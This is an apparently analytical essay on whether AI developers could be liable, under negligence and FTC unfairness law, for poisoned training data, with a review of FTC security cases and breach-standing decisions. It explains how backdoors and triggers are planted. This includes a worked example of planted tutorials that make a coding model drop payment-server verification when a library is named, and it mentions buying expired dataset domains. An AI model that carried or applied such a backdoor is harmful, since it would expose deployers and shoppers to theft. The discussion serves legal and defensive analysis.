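# Reasonable security duties as a model for liability over training data poisoning

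## What are training data poisoning and a duty of reasonable security?

Training data poisoning, a term from computer science, means deliberately planting or altering data that an artificial intelligence model will learn from, so that the model misbehaves. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea back at least to 2008 and to attacks on spam filters. Reasonable security is the level of protection that the law expects of a company. Courts and regulators judge it by the foreseeable risk and by the cost and availability of safeguards. In the United States it has mostly concerned companies that hold personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has enforced it for more than twenty years.

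A developer, meaning a company that trains AI models, faces a related problem. It gathers enormous amounts of material written by other people, some of whom may want to corrupt the resulting model. It is unsettled whether the developer should be liable for the harm that follows, and under what standard. The answer depends partly on how outside data reaches a model and partly on what lawyers mean by carelessness.

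### How outside data reaches a language model

A language model produces text by predicting one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's predictions of the next word are largely random. The training software checks each prediction against real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output. After training on millions of sentences, the model treats words such as "right", "around" and "back" as likely to come next.

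Training gives the developer a set of weights, not a searchable archive of the training text. Models sometimes repeat passages word for word, but in general nobody can inspect a finished model and find the page responsible for a particular answer.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, usually uses text from the open web. Developers want a lot of it because models improve with more data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text for that model at more than 10 trillion tokens. Some came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, some from OpenAI's own crawler (a program that visits and copies web pages), and some from private datasets obtained from third parties. The crawler's collection ran from about March 2013 to May 2026. The newest data of any kind dates from 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model went on the European market. Anthropic's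 *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists Common Crawl, along with datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where the public posts code and data.

An outsider can therefore get material into pretraining by publishing it where a crawler will find it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks on AI from the US standards agency NIST, points out that some datasets are lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace what the pages contain. When data is purchased, the buyer depends on the seller for its provenance, meaning the record of where the data came from, who handled it and whether it has changed.

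Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset to shape the model's behavior. A pretrained model can continue a passage of text, and developers then train it on examples of good answers so that it follows instructions. These examples are fewer and of higher quality than raw web text, which makes them easier to inspect, but outsiders still supply some of them. OpenAI has vendors and experienced professionals create samples of knowledge work, and it generates more material with its older models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A business that buys access to a model may also fine-tune it again on its own files. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, an article from the law firm Penningtons, lists those internal files among the places where bad data can enter.

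Developers also train models on people's reactions to them. In the procedure Anthropic describes, the model generates several responses to a prompt, human reviewers evaluate them for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and further training pushes the model toward the responses they preferred. Anthropic also trains on chats that users submit as feedback or agree to share. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company began training on prompts, suggestions and code snippets from individual accounts on Copilot, its coding assistant, on 24 April, unless the account holder opts out. Business accounts are exempt. Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own AI model, collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts them into signals of approval or disapproval, and can produce a new version of the model every five hours.

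Someone who wanted to influence this last kind of training might need only some accounts and patience, not a website. An old example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations with the public and, as Cinà and colleagues describe, picked up offensive statements from them.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. That part can be tiny. Penningtons cites a 2025 Anthropic finding that 250 documents can be enough.

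A backdoor is hidden behavior that a poisoned model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a word, phrase or pattern. To create one, an attacker adds training samples that contain the trigger, each paired with the output the attacker wants. During ordinary training, the model learns the link between trigger and output as it would any other regularity. Cinà and colleagues describe an early demonstration with traffic sign recognition software, which classified a plain stop sign correctly but classified the same sign as a speed limit when it carried the trigger, a yellow sticker.

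A trigger works best if it is rare in ordinary use, since users and testers are then unlikely to find it by accident. It can still be a term that some people type without knowing about the attack. If the trigger is the name of a piece of software, for example, programmers will type it in the course of their work, and the attacker need not touch the model again. Vassilev and colleagues mention models that suggest insecure code as one possible result of poisoning.

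Plenty of bad data reaches models without any attacker. For example, a model may suggest insecure code because it learned from the many outdated programming tutorials on the web. Penningtons uses "poisoning" for both deliberate and accidental corruption, while Vassilev and colleagues leave accidental flaws out of their subject. The narrower usage is better for questions of liability. A developer whose data somebody poisoned has failed, at most, to stop another person's wrongdoing, and courts often treat that as a separate question from whether the developer itself chose poor material. But the customer may see the same faulty code in both cases, and it could be hard to prove that someone planted its source.

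Poisoning also differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker gives malicious instructions to a finished model, either by typing them directly or by hiding them in a web page or document that the model reads during a task. Prompt injection does not change the model's weights, and the instructions lose their effect once they are no longer in the model's input. Poisoning happens during training, and its effect stays in the weights for every customer who uses the model. One web page could in principle be used for both attacks, if a crawler copied it for training and a finished model later read it during a search.

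### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify harm by the property that an attack damages. Congress defined the three usual properties in the part of the U.S. Code on federal agencies' information. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", which includes ensuring that information is authentic. Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". A thief who copies a hospital's patient records damages confidentiality, while an intruder who changes a patient's recorded blood type damages integrity and could do more harm, even if nobody learns a secret.

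Poisoning can damage availability or integrity. In an example from Cinà and colleagues, an attacker swaps the labels on training pictures of dogs and parrots. The resulting model makes mistakes for everyone, which they class as a loss of availability because legitimate users can no longer rely on it. They class a backdoor as a loss of integrity because it corrupts only the outputs that the attacker chose and leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs high. A routine accuracy test would tend to expose the swapped labels but miss the backdoor.

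The statutory definition of integrity fits web data a little awkwardly. An intruder who edits a hospital file has modified it improperly, but someone who posts a misleading page on their own website has altered nothing that belongs to the developer, and the crawler copies the page exactly as its author wrote it. Vassilev and colleagues avoid this problem for AI systems by focusing on the system's output. They say integrity fails when an attacker forces a system to perform against its intended objectives and in line with the attacker's own.

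### Negligence and unfair practices

Tort law is the body of rules, mostly made by state judges, under which people can sue those who wrongfully harm them. Negligence is the tort of carelessness. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four elements of negligence that the plaintiff, the person who sues, must ordinarily prove: duty, breach, causation and damage.

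Duty means that the defendant owed the plaintiff some measure of care, as a motorist does to a pedestrian. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung say that AI developers already owe this duty by default to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. They add that the general duty covers harm to people and property but extends only in limited ways to other injuries.

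A defendant breaches this duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. To decide what was reasonable, courts look at earlier decisions, expert opinion, statutes meant to prevent the same sort of harm, and the industry's safety standards and customs. If a company skipped a precaution that its competitors take, that is strong evidence of breach.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach and that the link between them is close enough for the law to recognize. Defendants are typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen. A third person's misconduct can break the link, and van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend for courts to relieve the defendant of liability if that misconduct was unforeseeable.

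Damage means a kind of injury that the law compensates. Physical injury and property damage normally qualify. Courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic loss, such as lost revenue. This matters for software because the loss is often only financial.

Under strict liability, by contrast, the seller of a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes, however careful the seller was. One reason courts give, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that a business can often bear or insure against such a loss more easily than an individual consumer can. Whether an AI model counts as a "product" for this purpose is open to argument.

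The FTC applies another test, under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act (U.S. Code, 2022). It may call a practice unfair only if three conditions hold. The practice must do consumers substantial harm or be likely to, they must have had no reasonable way to avoid that harm, and the harm must not be smaller than the good the practice does for them or for competition. A practice can therefore injure consumers and still be lawful, as the FTC accepts in its policy statement on unfairness. The cost of precautions matters under the last condition, because leaving out an expensive safeguard may keep prices down, and the FTC has to weigh that benefit against the harm. The FTC may also consider established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its decision.

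Like negligence, the unfairness test weighs harm against the cost of avoiding it. But a person who sues for negligence has already been injured and wants compensation, while the FTC can act when injury is only likely. The FTC's basic remedy is an order to stop, with civil penalties if the company later violates the order.

### An example: the poisoned coding model

Suppose a developer trains a model to write code, using web pages that its crawler collects, datasets that it buys from a vendor, and feedback from programmers who use earlier versions. Someone plants a batch of web pages that look like ordinary tutorials and forum answers. They all show how to take payments with a certain software library, a package of ready-made code that programmers build into their own products. Every code sample leaves out the step where an app confirms that it has reached the real payment server.

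The crawler copies the pages and the developer trains on them. The trained model nearly always writes sound code, but whenever a request names that library, it recommends code without the check. The library's name is the trigger, and the insecure recommendation is the backdoor.

A customer, a small company with a shopping app, asks the model for payment code that uses the library. The company is usually called a deployer because it uses the model in its business. The code runs and the payments go through, so the company ships it. The attacker later intercepts the app's traffic, poses as the payment server and takes money from shoppers.

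These shoppers have a real grievance, but their case against the developer is difficult. They never dealt with the developer, may not know it exists, and lost only money. The developer can also blame the attacker, who committed the theft, and the customer, which shipped the code, perhaps after too little review. But the developer chose the data, and neither the shoppers nor the customer could have examined it. The unfairness test avoids some of these obstacles because its wording covers substantial injury to consumers, whether or not they bought anything from the company. However, an FTC order to change a practice would not by itself repay the shoppers.

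The story so far does not show how careful the developer was. It may have screened every source and still missed the planted pages, or it may have trained on whatever the crawler collected. The difference would not matter under strict liability, provided that a court treated the model as a defective product, but it could decide a negligence case. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models, so there is little precedent for how a court would decide such a case. Should the developer pay only if it was careless, and if so, how should a court judge whether it was?

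## How have regulators decided which security practices are unreasonable?

Since 2002, the FTC has been judging whether companies were careless with data. It had little to start from, because no federal statute sets general security requirements for companies that hold consumer data, and the FTC Act dates from 1914. The agency has instead built up a standard one company at a time, mostly through settlements. Holding AI developers to "reasonable" care over training data would mean borrowing that standard, so it matters how precise it is and how far the courts have accepted it.

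### From broken promises to unfair security

Besides unfair practices, Section 5 forbids deceptive ones, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. The FTC's first security cases all alleged deception. If a company advertises strong security and does not provide it, the FTC can base its case on the company's claims and needs no general theory of good security. But a company can avoid such a case by making no promises about its security.

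*"Reasonable" Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (Wright and Hamin, 2024) traces the typical settlement back to the FTC's 2002 case against Microsoft. The FTC accused Microsoft of misdescribing its data and security practices. Under the consent order, a binding settlement, Microsoft had to write down and run a "comprehensive security program" suited to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data it collected. It had to put an employee in charge, identify risks to the data, choose its own safeguards, test them regularly and update the program based on the results.

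The FTC used much the same wording for most of the next two decades. Its orders typically lasted 20 years and required an assessment of the company's security every two years. In 2007, in an order against Guidance Software, it added a duty to choose service providers capable of protecting data, bind them by contract and monitor them. Guidance Software had not suffered from a provider's failure, so Wright and Hamin suspect the FTC was using the order to set a broader norm.

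Unfairness cases, which did not depend on any promise by the company, followed a few years after Microsoft. One of the earliest, in 2005, was against BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of warehouse stores, over failings that included sending data unencrypted and keeping customer information longer than necessary. Nearly all of these cases settled, and a settlement is neither an admission nor a court's ruling on the law. It took ten years for a federal appeals court to decide whether poor security could be an unfair practice.

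### The Wyndham decision on authority and fair notice

That decision was the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels and ran a network that connected to their computers. The FTC alleged that hackers broke into the network three times in 2008 and 2009. The first time, they guessed logins until they reached an administrator's account. The second time, they went unnoticed for two months, although they used the same malware as before. Altogether they took payment card data on more than 619,000 consumers, causing at least $10.6 million in fraud losses.

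The alleged failings were basic. Hotels stored card numbers in readable text, and at least one used "micros" as both the user ID and the password for a system made by Micros. Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case before trial, so the judges took these allegations as true and did not decide whether the company's security was unfair.

Wyndham first argued that the FTC had no authority over the matter, because a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimize the business itself. The judges knew of no legal support for that principle. They pointed to a rule of tort law under which a defendant whose conduct is careless because it creates a risk of someone else's misconduct can be liable when that misconduct happens, even if it is a crime. Wyndham did not claim that the break-ins were unforeseeable, and the judges thought such a claim would be particularly implausible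 for the second and third.

Wyndham also warned that the FTC would next regulate hotel door locks and sue supermarkets over banana peels. The judges replied that a supermarket that left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell would hardly deserve immunity.

If someone poisoned a developer's training data, the developer would probably raise the same objection about criminals. After Wyndham, that objection is weak against the FTC, at least where the attack was foreseeable.

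Wyndham's other argument was about fair notice, the constitutional rule that people must be able to tell what the law forbids before the government punishes them. The company said it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security practices the FTC required. Courts apply that demanding test when they defer to an agency's reading of the law, but Wyndham had repeatedly insisted that the FTC had issued nothing on cybersecurity that deserved deference. The judges reasoned that the court would therefore interpret the statute without deferring to the FTC, and that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute means. That standard is low for a civil law that regulates business, so the company only had to be able to foresee that a court could find its conduct unfair.

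The Third Circuit read the unfairness test as a cost-benefit analysis. It weighs the probability and expected size of the harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, at a given level of security, against the costs to consumers of investing in stronger security. Suppose a safeguard costs $50,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million theft from 5% to 1%. It prevents an expected loss of $400,000 a year, so a company that leaves it out will struggle to defend the decision. The judges did no such arithmetic for Wyndham. They did not need to, because the FTC had accused the company of using no firewalls at all at critical points in its network, rather than weak ones.

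The judges thought Wyndham could have learned something from the FTC's earlier work. A 2007 guidebook for businesses advised against many of the practices at issue, and a 2006 complaint against the payment processor CardSystems Solutions matched the accusations against Wyndham almost item by item. The judges found the consent orders much less useful, because the orders admit no liability and mostly concern what a company must do in future. They conceded it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have studied such documents. When they asked how a company would have known to do so, the FTC's lawyer could only answer that a careful general counsel pays attention to the agency.

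The decision settled that unreasonable security can be unfair, but the alleged failings in that case were glaring. The judges acknowledged that borderline cases would arise and said the Constitution does not require a law precise enough to eliminate them. A developer that carefully screened its training data but missed some planted pages would be much closer to the borderline than Wyndham was.

### What the FTC has faulted in 47 cases

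In a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Wright and Hamin tried to reconstruct the standard from the FTC's complaints. They began with 306 consumer protection cases that the agency's online library tags as "privacy and security". They kept those that involved a software vulnerability or an outsider's intrusion, which excluded physical theft, careless disposal of records and misconduct by insiders. They also excluded cases that did not rest solely on Section 5, such as those under the separate laws on children's and financial data. That left 47 cases from 2002 to 2024.

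Three of the 47 complaints concerned a specific false claim, such as advertising a kind of encryption the product did not have. The other 44 all contain the word "reasonable". The paper sorts the alleged failings in these 44 into categories, based on reading the complaints and checking the results with keyword searches.

| Practice the FTC faulted | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Storing consumer data without encryption | 20 |
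| Leaving commonly known vulnerabilities open | 17 |
| Failing to monitor or control access to the network | 14 |
| Failing to train staff | 12 |
| Failing to test or audit software, devices or networks | 11 |
| Allowing weak or easily guessed passwords | 10 |
| Keeping data with no business need for it | 10 |
| Failing to limit access to data by business need | 8 |
| Failing to oversee service providers | 8 |
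| Having no process for outside reports of vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Installing security updates late or not at all | 5 |
| Not using multifactor authentication | 3 |

The counts are a rough guide. For known vulnerabilities, Wright and Hamin give a total of 17 but name only 14 complaints. More importantly, the FTC usually alleges that a list of failings was unreasonable "taken together", so a complaint doesn't show whether any one failing would have broken the law by itself, or whether fixing some of them would have been enough. And since the companies nearly always settled, the table shows what the commissioners believed was unreasonable, and courts have seldom ruled on whether they were right.

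Most of these practices concern keeping intruders out of a system or limiting what they can take once inside. But someone can poison a model by publishing web pages, without breaking into anything. The entries on testing and on service providers are more relevant, since a developer can test a model and can ask a data vendor where its material came from. The FTC's complaint against the computer maker Lenovo is also a precedent for checking what other people supply, because it criticized the company's standards for third-party software and the training of the staff who tested it.

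### How the FTC argues that a practice was unreasonable

Wright and Hamin found that the FTC supports its accusations in three main ways. One is to show that the danger was public knowledge. For example, the FTC's complaint against the clothing company Guess said that experts had been warning about certain attacks on websites since at least 1997 and that reports of successful attacks began in 2000. In 2022 the agency told Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace, that publicly reported incidents since 2013 had shown the danger of storing passwords and access keys in GitHub repositories.

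The FTC also points to cheap fixes that companies ignored. TRENDnet, which sold internet-connected cameras, left login details unencrypted, and the FTC noted that free software for securing them had been publicly available since 2008. Under the cost-benefit test, a company can hardly argue that consumers benefited from the savings if the safeguard was free.

Finally, the FTC cites its own earlier cases. It reminded Drizly that its 2018 complaint against Uber had described similar failings, including reused credentials and access keys exposed on GitHub. Each complaint can make the next one easier to justify, even though no judge has ruled on the first. This saves work for an agency with few staff, but the standard then rests partly on the agency's own earlier assertions.

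The standard has also changed. Between 2008 and 2011, the FTC faulted four companies for not making people change their passwords periodically. In 2016 its website carried a post suggesting that organizations rethink the practice, because research had found that it did not improve security. Wright and Hamin found no complaint after 2016 that faults a company for not requiring periodic changes. Multifactor authentication, which requires something like a phone or a security key in addition to a password, has become more prominent in complaints. The FTC mentioned its absence in complaints against the laboratory LabMD in 2013 and Uber in 2018, but the three complaints that Wright and Hamin count under multifactor authentication all date from 2022 to 2024.

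A standard built this way can keep up with research more easily than a fixed list in a statute, but it tends to lag behind attackers. A company hit by a new kind of attack, before experts have warned of it or a cheap defense exists, has a good answer to the FTC's usual arguments. Liability for poisoning therefore depends heavily on how well known the attacks are and whether affordable defenses work.

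### LabMD and the limits of ordering a company to be reasonable

LabMD was a small medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), someone, presumably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on her computer in 2005, against company policy. The manager had shared her whole documents folder, which came to hold a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and other details of 9,300 people.

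In February 2008, a data security firm called Tiversa found and downloaded the file. Tiversa then tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that other people were searching for the file and that it had spread across file-sharing networks. LabMD refused and removed LimeWire. In 2009, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

The FTC issued a complaint in 2013, and LabMD, unusually, fought it. An administrative law judge at the agency dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not shown that anyone suffered or was likely to suffer substantial injury. The commissioners reversed the dismissal in 2016. They held that the disclosure was itself a privacy harm, and that leaving the file exposed was likely to cause substantial injury. They ordered LabMD to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, in terms close to those the FTC had used since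 the Microsoft case.

The appeals court threw out the order in June 2018 because the order "contains no prohibitions" and did not require LabMD to stop any particular practice. To show why this mattered, the judges imagined the FTC going to court to enforce such a command. In their example, the FTC says that LabMD's program lacks some measure, *x*, and is therefore not reasonably designed. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need *x*, and the FTC's equally qualified expert disagrees. The trial judge cannot determine from the order which expert is right. If the judge requires *x* anyway, the FTC can come back and ask for *y*, then *z*, and the court ends up managing the company's computers. Meanwhile, LabMD could face penalties of up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day that a violation continued.

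A narrower order might have been upheld. The judges suggested that the FTC could have based its case on the LimeWire installation alone and required LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs.

The judges assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's negligent failure to maintain reasonable security had invaded patients' privacy and was an unfair practice. They said that an unfair practice must offend a well-established legal standard found in the Constitution, a statute or the common law (the law judges make through their decisions). The FTC had not said which of these it relied on, but the judges thought it was plainly the common law of negligence. Three years earlier, the Third Circuit had accepted that the FTC might have to prove more than the three conditions in the unfairness test, but it did not say what.

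If the Eleventh Circuit is right about the source of the FTC's security standard, that standard is closely related to the ordinary law of negligence, which helps anyone who wants to apply it in private lawsuits. The problem with the order is also less serious for a liability rule, because a jury in a negligence case decides whether a company's past conduct was careless and does not order the company to "be reasonable" for 20 years under threat of daily fines. LabMD is a bigger obstacle for a regulator that wants to tell an AI developer how to handle its data in future, because the regulator would have to name specific measures.

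The FTC responded by writing more detailed orders. Wright and Hamin examined 14 orders issued after the decision and found that 12 required routine penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Eight required controls on access to data, six required multifactor authentication and three required code review. Some orders were tailored to the company's failure. For instance, D-Link, which makes routers and cameras, had to provide automatic updates to the software built into its devices. The order against Drizly also bound its chief executive personally. For ten years, he had to set up a security program at any future company he led that collected data on more than 25,000 people.

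These orders still include the general duty to identify foreseeable risks and design safeguards against them, alongside the specific items. Wright and Hamin see the mixture as a strength, since specific duties are easy to check and the general one can adapt as technology changes. But the general duty looks a lot like the wording that the Eleventh Circuit rejected. These companies settled, so none tested it on appeal.

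### When the product itself is insecure

Most regulatory cases are about stolen data, but a poisoned model is a product that behaves wrongly, so the cases about insecure products are more useful. The FTC's *In the Matter of HTC America Inc* (2013) concerned flaws that HTC, a phone maker, introduced when it customized Android, Google's operating system. Android normally makes an app get the user's permission before it can use the microphone. HTC added its own voice recorder, which had this permission, but left out the code to check whether other apps had it. Any app could therefore record through HTC's recorder without asking the user. This and similar flaws were present on about 18.3 million phones.

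The FTC alleged that the vulnerabilities in HTC's phones put consumers at risk, but not that anyone had exploited them. It pointed out that criminals were already writing Android malware to record calls and send text messages at the owner's expense. It also stressed that a fix would have cost little, since a few lines of permission-checking code would have closed some of the holes. HTC had not tested its software adequately and had no process for receiving warnings from outside researchers. The settlement required HTC to patch the affected phones and set up a security program covering the development of new ones.

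HTC's mistake resembles the one in the poisoned shopping app, where the code never checks that it has reached the real payment server. HTC's own engineers left out the check, while in the poisoning example an attacker arranged for the model to leave it out. HTC could have found the problem by reading its own code, but a developer cannot find a backdoor by reading a model's weights.

In 2016 the FTC settled a similar case against ASUS over its home routers. Every router came with "admin" as both the username and the password, and consumers could leave them unchanged. In 2015 a researcher caught hackers using other flaws to change routers' settings and take control of their owners' web traffic. Hackers had already used flaws in the routers' storage features to get into more than 12,900 consumers' storage devices. The router's update tool often told people that they had the latest software when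 they did not. The settlement required ASUS to notify customers about updates and other ways to protect themselves. A company's duty can therefore continue after the sale, which could matter for a developer that discovers a backdoor in a model its customers are already using.

The closest case to a poisoned model is probably the FTC's *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc.*, which the agency announced in December 2025. Illusory, also known as Nomad, ran a "bridge" for moving cryptocurrency between separate networks. When a user sent assets to the bridge, it locked them and issued new tokens of the same value on the other network. The bridge used smart contracts, programs that carry out a transaction automatically when certain conditions are met. In June 2022 Nomad released an inadequately tested update. The update interacted with an existing entry in the contract in a way that stopped the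 bridge from properly checking whether messages were genuine, so people could withdraw assets that were not theirs.

Hackers noticed the flaw on August 1 and within hours drained about $186 million from Nomad's bridge through hundreds of nearly identical transactions. Nomad recovered about $37.5 million, partly from friendly hackers who had taken assets to keep them safe. The FTC put users' losses at more than $100 million.

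According to the FTC, Nomad's tests had mostly checked whether the contract accepted valid messages, not whether it rejected invalid ones. Engineers had warned executives about the lack of testing months before the attack. Nomad also lacked a "circuit breaker" to halt suspicious transactions, though its own marketing had called it absurd to run a bridge without one. During the attack, the company had to rely on an engineer who was sending snippets of code by chat from a plane.

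The unfairness charge was that Nomad failed to use "reasonable and appropriate software development practices". The program treated false messages as genuine, which is a failure of integrity, and users lost money. The case did not involve private records. The shoppers in the poisoning example also lost money. That their loss was financial could be a serious obstacle in a negligence suit, but the FTC readily treated the Nomad users' financial loss as substantial injury.

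The comparison has limits. Nomad had advertised itself as "security-first", and its own staff had told it what was wrong. Also, a tester can easily think of sending an invalid message to a payment system, but is unlikely to guess a backdoor's trigger. The case is good evidence that careless development can be an unfair practice, but weaker evidence that a developer should have caught a well-hidden backdoor. Like most of the others, it ended in a settlement, so no court examined the theory.

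### Recent orders and the FTC's caution about AI

The FTC has continued to bring ordinary security cases under the current administration. In May 2025 it finalized an order against the web hosting company GoDaddy, after several breaches gave attackers access to customers' sites and data. The FTC alleged that GoDaddy had failed to use multifactor authentication or monitor for threats while advertising "award-winning security". The order requires a security program that protects the integrity of the hosting service as well as its confidentiality, so it covers both tampering and theft.

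The FTC brought a case against Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools, after a breach that affected more than 10 million students. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the FTC approved the final order on 5 June 2026, after modifying its December proposal. *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, credits the group's own comments for stronger provisions on data minimization, which means collecting and keeping no more data than necessary. That principle would be awkward to apply to AI developers, who generally want as much text as they can get.

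The proposed orders against Illuminate and Illusory would both expire after ten years. *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders with Illuminate Education*, a post on the law blog Inside Privacy, contrasts this with the agency's longstanding policy of 20 years. A shorter term makes settlement less burdensome for companies. It may also be more realistic, because few security measures that the FTC could have specified in 2006 would still be adequate today.

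None of these cases concerned poisoned training data, and no category in Wright and Hamin's list covers it. The FTC has also become more cautious about AI products. In 2024 it settled with Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, over a feature that could generate detailed customer reviews with no basis in the user's experience. In December 2025 it set that order aside, concluding that the complaint did not establish a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The Rytr case concerned what customers might do with a tool that worked as intended, so the reversal does not rule out action over a model with a security flaw. But the FTC acted against HTC on the basis of risk alone, and it seems less likely to do the same to an AI developer now, though it would have a stronger case if a poisoned model had already cost consumers money.

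Even then, the consumers might not get their money back. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not seek compensation in federal court under the provision it had relied on, and Wright and Hamin describe the remaining routes as arduous. The FTC's proposed order for Illusory would require the company to return the money it recovered after the attack, but not to cover the rest of its users' losses. People who want compensation for a company's poor security usually have to sue the company themselves.

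## How have courts handled negligence claims after data breaches?

Victims of data breaches often sue, and negligence is one of their usual claims. Maatman and Riley report in *VIDEO* that American plaintiffs filed about 1,822 data privacy class actions (lawsuits in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position) in 2025, compared with 1,488 in 2024 and 109 in 2018. Yet courts have rarely decided whether a company's security was reasonable, because plaintiffs must first get past several other obstacles, and most cases end before that point.

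### Standing

A federal court first asks whether the plaintiff has standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute. The plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and that the court could remedy. Someone who has lost money to identity thieves can usually show this. But many people learn only that a criminal has their data and may use it.

The leading case on such risks, the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), concerned inaccurate credit reports rather than hacking. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold a service that compared consumers' names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software checked only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. After running a credit check, a car dealership refused to sell to one of them, Sergio Ramirez. He sued on behalf of 8,185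 people under a statute that requires reasonable procedures to keep credit reports accurate.

TransUnion had sent businesses misleading reports about 1,853 of these people. The Court held that this group had suffered a harm much like defamation and could seek damages. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts about them had stayed in TransUnion's own files during the months at issue. The risk that the company might send the alerts out later was not enough. The Court added that a plaintiff who faces an imminent and substantial risk of harm can ask for an order to prevent it, and that exposure to a risk might support damages if it causes a separate injury.

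Appeals courts have used that leeway differently. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), the Third Circuit let a former employee sue over a substantial risk of identity theft because she said the risk had already caused her distress and expense. The Fourth Circuit was stricter in *Christopher Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company* (2025), in which Judge Richardson considered a breach that compromised nearly 3 million driver's license numbers. According to the plaintiffs, hackers typed publicly available details into the insurer's online quote form, which automatically filled in the license numbers.

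Two of the four plaintiffs had found their numbers on the dark web. Richardson compared their injury to the publication of private facts, a traditional tort, and let them seek damages. The court rejected the claims of the other two, who could show only a risk of identity theft, some worry and the time they had spent checking their accounts. According to Baird Holm's *An Update as to Standing in Data Breach Class Actions*, the judges thought that the risk depended on too many steps. A criminal would have to buy the number, combine it with other personal data and use it before the owner renewed the license.

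In some places, even publication on the dark web may not be enough to establish standing. Loewenson (2025) notes in *The Question of Standing in Leaks of Non-‘Salacious’ Data* that the Seventh Circuit rejected a similar claim in 2023 because it saw a license number as a neutral fact, neither embarrassing nor private. According to Orrick (2026), the Eleventh Circuit's precedents typically require specific evidence of misuse, though data on sale in a dark web marketplace would count. In *Georgia Federal Court Holds That To Establish Article III Standing To Sue*, Maatman, Bjork and Garippo (2026) describe a judge in that circuit dismissing a case against Bitcoin Depot, a cryptocurrency ATM company, because the plaintiff had not alleged any such misuse.

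Courts give medical data more protection. In *Black v. IEC Group*, an employee of a health plan administrator accidentally emailed a spreadsheet of members' health information to other members. *Ninth Circuit Holds Disclosure of Health Information Can Establish Standing* (Elbert, Rozen and Kiefer, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit found standing without any identity theft or financial loss, because the disclosure resembled a breach of confidence. The court did not decide whether plaintiffs would have standing if a hacker had entered a system but nobody could show that the hacker took or read anything.

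The Supreme Court had a chance to settle some of these disagreements. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (McCarron, 2026), the insurer in the Holmes case argued that it should not face a claim based on publication when a criminal, not the company, had published the numbers. The parties then settled, and *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the Court dismissed the petition in May. The outcome therefore still depends heavily on where the plaintiff sues, and state courts set their own rules on standing.

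### Duty and the hacker's crime

In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered a negligence claim over a data breach at UPMC, a large medical center. UPMC required its employees to provide their Social Security numbers, bank details and other information. Hackers took the data of all 62,000 current and former employees and, according to the complaint, used it to file fraudulent tax returns. The employees said UPMC had failed to encrypt the data properly or to set up adequate firewalls and authentication.

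Two lower courts held that UPMC owed the employees no duty to protect the data. The trial judge feared hundreds of thousands of lawsuits and saw no generally accepted standard of care for a jury to apply. The judge also thought that companies already had enough reason to protect their data and were themselves victims of the hackers. On appeal, the majority added that it was unnecessary to make employers spend heavily on security "when there was no true way to prevent data breaches altogether". One judge dissented, arguing that a duty of care can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent all harm.

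The trial judge had relied on *Cooney v. Chicago Public Schools* (2010), in which an Illinois appeals court refused to create a duty to safeguard information after a mailing revealed personal details of more than 1,700 former school employees. The court noted that the legislature had required organizations only to notify people of a disclosure. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019) points to similar reasoning by intermediate appeals courts in other states.

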